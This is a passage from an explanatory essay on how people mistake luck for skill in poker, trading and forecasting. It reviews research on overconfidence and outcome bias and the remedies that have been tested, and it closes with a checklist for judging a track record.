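Simon Gervais and Terrance Odean modelled the same problem for traders in *Learning to Be Overconfident* (2001). In their model, traders don't know their own ability at first and estimate it from their successes and failures, but give the successes too much weight.

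As a simplified example, suppose skilled traders are right 60% of the time and ordinary ones 50%. As with a player's wins and losses, each success should multiply the odds that a trader is skilled by 1.2, and each failure by 0.8. One success and one failure together multiply the odds by 0.96, so an ordinary trader, who is right half the time, will slowly learn that they are not skilled.

Now suppose the trader exaggerates the evidence from each success by 10%, so that each success multiplies the odds by 1.32. One success and one failure then multiply the odds by 1.056, so a trader who is right half the time grows more confident of being skilled. The table shows the trader's belief, starting from an even chance of being skilled.

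| Record | Correct probability of being skilled | The biased trader's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 successes, 10 failures | 40% | 63% |
| 50 successes, 50 failures | 11% | 94% |

In this example, a trader will eventually learn the truth if they exaggerate by less than about 4%, and otherwise never will. Gervais and Odean found that overconfidence tends to grow early in a career and then shrink with experience.

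Two later studies fit the model. In *Online Investors* (2002), Brad Barber and Odean followed 1,607 people who switched from trading by phone to trading online in the 1990s. Before the switch, they had beaten the market by more than 2 percentage points a year. Afterwards, they traded more often and more speculatively, and trailed the market by more than 3 points. Regression to the mean can explain why their lead disappeared, but not why they fell so far behind. Overconfidence is one explanation for the extra trading, though the convenience of trading online probably contributed.

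Gilles Hilary and Lior Menzly's *Does Past Success Lead Analysts to Become Overconfident?* (2006) found that analysts who had forecast company earnings more accurately than the median over the previous four quarters tended to make a next forecast that was less accurate and further from the consensus. The end of a lucky streak could explain some of the lost accuracy, but not the move away from the consensus.

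### How an upswing becomes expensive

An upswing is most harmful when it persuades someone to raise their stakes. Take the player who won 20 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands, but whose true rate was best estimated at about 5. At tables with a $2 big blind, the player has won $4,000. Believing that 20 is their true rate, they move up to tables with a $10 big blind. Suppose their true rate at the old tables is exactly 5, and the opponents at the new tables are good enough to cut anyone's win rate by 8.

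| | What the player expects | What the player should expect |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate per 100 hands at the $2 tables | +20 | +5 |
| Result of the next 10,000 hands at the $2 tables | +$4,000 | +$1,000 |
| Win rate per 100 hands at the $10 tables | +12 | −3 |
| Result of the next 10,000 hands at the $10 tables | +$12,000 | −$3,000 |

Moving up therefore costs the player $4,000 on average over the next 10,000 hands and makes the swings five times as large in dollars. Luck gives the total over 10,000 hands a standard deviation of 900 big blinds, or $9,000 at the new tables, so the player has a 46% chance of losing at least the $4,000 they won. At the old tables the chance was about 0.3%. At the new tables it would be 16% even if the opponents were no better than the old ones.

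Losing $3,000 is unlikely to correct the player's mistake. If the true rate were +12, as the player believes, a result that bad would still happen about one time in 20, so the player can blame bad luck and keep playing.

The evidence that people raise their stakes after winning is mixed. *Wins, Windfalls and Willpower*, a study of nearly 25,000 Australian online sports bettors described by Edelstein (2026) in *Study*, found that winners bet more and losers sought longer odds. In the slot-machine experiments on early wins, people who felt more in control placed bigger bets in the first experiment but not the second. *The illusion of control drives bet size and reward anticipation*, a study of 45 pathological and 45 recreational gamblers, also links a sense of control to bigger bets.

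Online bettors in 2010, however, seem to have become more cautious in one respect as they won. Popular Science's *Are ‘Lucky Streaks’ Real?* reports that their chance of winning the next bet rose from 57% after two wins in a row to 76% after six, apparently because they chose safer odds as the streak went on. Some of that rise may come from bettors who always choose safe odds, since they are more likely to have long streaks. If half of all bettors always back 50% chances and the other half always back 80% chances, the average chance of winning the next bet rises from 65% at the start to 76% among those who have won four in a row, even though nobody changes their habits. Bettors who chose safer odds may also have raised their stakes.

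### Mistaking bad luck for a lack of skill

People who expect too much can also blame themselves for results that are nobody's fault. In *The Influence of Initial Beliefs on Judgments of Probability*, Yu and Lagnado (2012) had 53 people play 80 rounds on simulated slot machines. Each play cost 5 pence and lost the player just over a penny on average. The largest prize was 10 pence. Of the players, 27 saw an accurate list of prizes, while the other 26 saw a list with extra prizes of up to 100 pence, which the machines never paid.

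Afterwards, 8 of the 26 people who had seen the false list said that playing required skill to avoid bad luck or bad streaks, compared with only one person in the other group. Yu and Lagnado suggest that players who were waiting for the large prizes blamed their own lack of skill when the prizes did not come. The groups were small and answered this question only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

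An upswing can create the same kind of false expectation. A poker player who believes their true rate is 20 will see an ordinary month at 5 as a slump and may abandon a sound strategy to fix it.

A player who never had an upswing can make a worse mistake by quitting a profitable game. If 1,000 players with a true rate of 5 all planned to quit when behind after 10,000 hands, about 290 would quit. At $2 tables, each of those 290 would give up about $10,000 in expected winnings over the next 100,000 hands.

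Players who underrate themselves and quit stay wrong longer than overconfident players who keep playing, because they never see the results that would have changed their minds. The overconfident players collect more evidence, even if they explain some of it away. Jerker Denrell and James March called this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either.

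A decision to quit should rest on the whole record, not just the latest results. Suppose a player wins 8 big blinds per 100 hands over 100,000 hands, then loses 10 per 100 over the next 10,000. If players' true win rates average zero with a standard deviation of 5, the estimate of this player's true rate falls only from 6.0 to 4.9, and the player should keep going. For a new player, the same loss over 10,000 hands gives an estimate of −2.4, which is a good reason to stop or at least play for lower stakes.

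## Which remedies have been tested

People show outcome bias even when they know about it. Most students in Baron and Hershey's experiments thought that outcomes should not count, but counted them anyway. Researchers have since tried warnings, changes to the way people judge a case, and training. Few of these experiments involved judging a player's or trader's track record. Most measured blame for an accident, ratings of an employee or answers to short problems, so applying the results to track records takes some guesswork.

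### Warnings and instructions

In research on lawsuits against auditors, warning evaluators about the influence of the outcome had only a weak effect alone. Instructions worked better when they stressed that using the outcome is an error of reasoning, or that the evaluation was a serious matter. Timing may also matter. A legal study that instructed people before they heard the evidence found significantly less hindsight bias in both of its test cases.

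Explaining hindsight bias to participants also failed to reduce it in a 1996 experiment by Pohl and Hell, which Kneer and Skoczeń (2022) cite in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*.

### Changing how people judge a case

Kneer and Skoczeń tested several other remedies in ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 people. In one story, a farmer houses her workers beside a river that flooded two years earlier. This year she spends the flood-protection money on new kitchens, and either the river stays low or a sudden storm floods the houses and kills three people. In a second story, a driver speeds through a usually deserted crossing and either meets nobody or hits another car.

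The table shows how much more people blamed the farmer or driver after the bad outcome than after the harmless one, in standard deviations.

| What participants did | Flood story | Driving story |
|---|---|---|
| Judged one case, knowing how it ended | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Estimated the risk before learning the outcome | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Compared two cases that differed only in outcome | 0.49 | below 0.28 |
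| Read both endings, then learned which one happened | 0.48 | not significant |
| Heard an expert's estimate of the risk | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Estimating the risk first barely reduced the effect of the outcome on blame, and the reduction was not significant with both stories pooled. But these participants only estimated a probability, and they judged the decision after learning the outcome. If a reviewer rates the whole decision without knowing the result and never changes the rating, the result cannot influence it. This is practical for a poker hand or an old trade, but not for a famous failure, whose result the reviewer already knows.

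Beel and colleagues (2023) suggest that reviewers accept or reject a paper without seeing the results of its experiments. They cite a survey in which editorial board members were mostly positive about the idea, but this support does not show that it works.

Reading both endings helped more. It roughly halved the gap in the flood story, which was 0.94 in that experiment's comparison group. The outcome also no longer had a significant effect on how likely people thought the harm had been or how negligent they thought the person was. A reviewer can copy this by imagining that a losing trade had won and asking what they would then have written.

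The expert's estimate worked best overall. When an expert witness in the flood story put the chance of a flood at 5%, people judged the risk about equally whether or not the flood came, although over half of them still put it above 5%. Kneer and Skoczeń warn that expert figures need care because they are so influential. A wrong figure would presumably mislead people just as effectively. In poker, the probability can be calculated from the cards, and in forecasting, a crowd's earlier estimate can be used.

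All of these experiments measured judgements within a single online session, so they can't tell us how long the benefits last.

### Comparing two people side by side

Kneer and Skoczeń's comparison of two cases reduced the bias, but experiments by Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016), reported in *Overcoming the outcome bias*, found the opposite. Participants judged someone who had meant to be fair but got a bad result, someone who had acted selfishly but got a good result, or both. Those who judged both gave the outcomes more weight, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The same thing happened when participants recommended how to divide money between investment managers.

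The two findings probably differ because Kneer and Skoczeń's two farmers made the same decision with the same information, while Sezer and colleagues' pairs differed in both intentions and outcomes. Anyone comparing the farmers could see that only luck separated them, but in the other pairs, outcomes were easier to compare than intentions. Real traders and players also differ in both, so an assessor should rate each one separately first. Drawing people's attention to intentions before revealing the outcomes also helped when they had to judge two others together.

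Side-by-side comparison does have a use in hiring. *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (Bohnet, Geen and Bazerman, 2016) found that evaluators who compared candidates directly paid more attention to individual performance and less to group stereotypes. This helps if the performance figures are reliable, but not if they mostly reflect luck.

Francesca Gino, a co-author of the 2016 outcome-bias article, was later accused of falsifying data in other studies, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors, a site where her collaborators report who handled the data for their joint papers, the other three authors state that she did not collect data for any of the article's five experiments.

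### Asking people to explain or answer for their process

If judges overrate outcomes because they forget the reasons for a decision, a written explanation should help. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, tested this on 89 senior auditors from two large accounting firms. Each senior rated a junior, Sam, who had noticed that a division's revenue was growing while its staff and floor space shrank by about a fifth. Sam did extra checks, went over budget, and found either a misstatement in the accounts or an innocent explanation.

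On a scale from −5 to 5, the seniors gave Sam 3.26 on average when the checks found a misstatement and 1.65 when they did not. Half of the seniors also saw a detailed note in the budget file explaining why Sam had investigated. The note did not significantly change the gap. When the checks found nothing, seniors who saw the note were more likely to see the overspending as a normal cost of an audit, but their ratings of Sam stayed low. Brazel and colleagues had failed to reduce the effect in three studies. The earlier study they were replicating had also tried having Sam consult the senior beforehand, with little success.

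Better measurements of performance may reduce bias more than better explanations do. Ferguson (2025) compared coaches' ratings of professional football players after narrow wins and narrow losses. Coaches cut their ratings sharply after narrow losses, and player turnover tripled. The bias was smaller when ratings drew on more complete objective measures of performance. Those measures were not randomly assigned, so other differences could explain part of the result.

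Process accountability means telling people in advance that they will have to justify how they decide, whatever the result. Its main aim is to change their decisions. In a ten-month tournament, Welton Chang and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to answer for their accuracy, their reasoning, both or neither (*Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, 2017).

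Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. However, the reasoning group shared knowledge that made other people more accurate. A group held accountable for both was more accurate than the reasoning group and shared knowledge better than the accuracy group. This is fairly strong evidence against judging forecasters by process alone, at least where they get regular feedback.

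### Short courses in statistics

Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, taught the law of large numbers, the rule that larger random samples tend to resemble their source more closely. The 347 participants were adults and high school students. One group read a four-page explanation and watched an experimenter draw samples of 1, 4 and 25 gumballs from an urn that was 70% blue. Another read three worked examples, and a third did both, which took about 25 minutes.

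Everyone then answered open questions, such as whether a man who has played two slot machines for a few minutes a day should trust his own results over those of someone who has played them for years.

| Training | Answers that mentioned chance or sample size | Share of those answers that used the idea well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% |
| One-sentence reminder of the rule | 44% | 58% |
| Explanation and urn | 56% | 67% |
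| Worked examples | 54% | 66% |
| Both | 64% | 71% |

The reminder did almost nothing, so the lessons probably did more than prompt people to mention a rule they already knew. The worked examples were all about things that are easy to measure, such as sports results, but they helped just as much with questions about matters of taste. But participants took the test immediately after the training, and Fong and colleagues had deliberately left out problems that almost nobody solves without training.

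Their last experiment better tested whether the lessons last outside the classroom. They telephoned 193 men taking an introductory statistics course, half in the first week of term and half in the last, and presented the call as a survey of opinions about sport. When they asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse the next season, 16% of the men called in the first week gave an answer based on chance, compared with 37% of those called in the last week. When they asked why early-season batting averages are so extreme, the share was 50% in the first week and 70% in the last.

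After the course, 63% of students still explained an ordinary case of regression to the mean without mentioning chance. The course also had no effect on two other questions. One asked whether the better of two squash players should prefer a tie-breaker of one point or five. They should prefer five, because a longer tie-breaker favours skill. A player who wins 60% of points wins a one-point tie-breaker 60% of the time and a race to five points 73% of the time. Fong and colleagues could not explain why the course didn't help with this question.

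Longer training seems to have larger effects. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988), in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, found large gains in statistical reasoning about everyday events among graduate students in psychology and medicine, but not in chemistry. This suggests that the content of the course matters, not just the years of study.

### Games, videos and forecasting lessons

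*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) compared an instructional video with a computer game that gave players practice and personal feedback. In the first experiment, both targeted the bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than others), confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) and the fundamental attribution error (explaining behaviour by character instead of circumstances). In the second, they targeted anchoring (staying too close to an initial number), social projection (assuming others think as one does) and representativeness (judging by resemblance), which Tversky and Kahneman blamed for the law of small numbers.

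City, University of London gives the average reduction in bias:

| Experiment | Training | Immediately | At least two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Game | 46% | 35% |
| First | Video | 19% | 20% |
| Second | Game | 32% | 24% |
| Second | Video | 25% | 19% |

These effects are large for a single session, and they appeared even on kinds of problem the training had not covered. The fundamental attribution error and representativeness are both close to mistaking luck for skill. But neither experiment targeted outcome bias or belief in the hot hand, so we can only guess whether the training would reduce those.

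Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested whether the game helps when nobody mentions bias. Their 290 business and other professional students played it before or after an unannounced case in one of their courses, depending on the class schedule. The students had to decide whether a racing team should compete when the data showed that its engine was almost certain to fail, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions*. Students who had already played the game were 29% less likely to choose the inferior option that the case was designed to make tempting. PsyPost notes that this is a single field experiment that other researchers need to repeat.

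Forecasting tournaments have tested the effects of training over longer periods. The Good Judgment Project gave randomly chosen volunteers a lesson of less than an hour on probability, including how to start from the frequency of similar past events. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Chang and colleagues report that the lesson improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of four yearly tournaments. The benefit carried over to questions on a wide range of subjects and lasted well beyond the day of the lesson.

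The gain is useful but small. A forecaster who would have averaged 0.20 would average about 0.18 or 0.19, and 100 questions are often too few to detect that difference for one person. The experiment also measured how well people forecast events, not how well they judged other forecasters.

### Decision journals and the warning against "resulting"

Annie Duke, a former professional poker player who writes about decisions, uses the poker term "resulting" for judging a decision by its result. In The Learner Lab's podcast *Overcoming the Outcome Bias with Annie Duke and Övül Sezer*, she and the psychologist Övül Sezer, whose experiments showed the drawback of side-by-side comparison, discuss how to avoid resulting. Their advice is sound, but it amounts to a warning, and the evidence on warnings is discouraging.

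A decision journal is a more concrete proposal. Before acting, the writer records the options, the reasons and the probability of each result, then rereads the entry once the result is known. The studies above tested parts of this. Writing down the reasons did not help the auditors' juniors, and estimating the risk in advance had little effect on blame. Neither study closely matches a journal, because the juniors wrote their notes for someone else to read and the estimates concerned a stranger's decision.

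The best argument for keeping a journal of forecasts is that it produces data, which is useful even if the journal doesn't make anyone less biased. People misremember how confident they were, and a dated forecast gives them a record to check. After 200 entries with probabilities, the writer can calculate a Brier score and see whether events they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time.

### The costs of ignoring results

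Judging people only by their process can protect those who are good at explaining failure, especially when the judge knows less than they did. In their research review *The outcome effect*, Mertins, Salbador and Long (2013) say the aim should be to keep the relevant information in an outcome without misusing it.

People can also learn to pass a review. Suppose 80% of good analysts and 20% of poor ones pass a review of their written reasoning. Passing then multiplies the odds that an analyst is good by 4. If the poor analysts learn what reviewers like to read and 60% of them start to pass, passing multiplies the odds by only 1.33. That is weaker evidence than two wins in the earlier example, where a good player wins 60% of games and an ordinary one wins 50%.

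*Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?* (Tomasik, 2013) argues that judging by outcomes is sometimes the best way to improve performance, but that judging by expected value makes more sense when we already know a lot about what works or when repeated trial and error isn't feasible. The length of the record also matters. If a poker player loses 10 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands, the standard error is 9, so the loss is 1.1 standard errors and a careful review of their play should count for more than the result. Over 200,000 hands, the standard error falls to 2, so the same loss rate is five standard errors and no explanation should outweigh it.

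Judging people by their outcomes discourages them from taking sensible risks. An auditor who expects a poor rating for a check that finds nothing may stop checking.

### A checklist for assessing a record

"Tested on people" means that an experiment found that people judged better when they took the step or something close to it. "Tested on data" means that the step gave better estimates or predictions from real records. "Only reasoned" means that the step rests on arithmetic or argument.

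| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose the measure, the period and the number of results before looking at the record. | Only reasoned |
| 2. Calculate how far chance alone could move the result, and how long a streak it would produce. | Tested on people, as a lesson in sample size; the effect was moderate |
| 3. Rate a sample of decisions without knowing the results, and leave the ratings alone. | Only reasoned; estimating the risk first and then judging again helped little |
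| 4. If you know the result, imagine the opposite one and judge the decision again. | Tested on people |
| 5. Get the odds at the time from a source with no stake in the verdict. | Tested on people |
| 6. Subtract the luck you can measure, using a rule fixed in advance. | Tested on data, mainly in poker |
| 7. Move the estimate towards the average of similar people, by more if the record is short. | Tested on data |
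| 8. Ask how many other people you would have noticed if they had done this well. | Only reasoned |
| 9. Check the person's results in a later period that played no part in choosing them. | Tested on data |
| 10. Count independent events, not bets. | Tested on data, in simulations |
| 11. Rate each candidate separately before comparing them. | Tested on people |
| 12. Give results more weight, and explanations less, as the record grows. | Only reasoned |
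| 13. For your own results, keep a complete record with dated probabilities, and apply the same steps to wins and losses. | Only reasoned |
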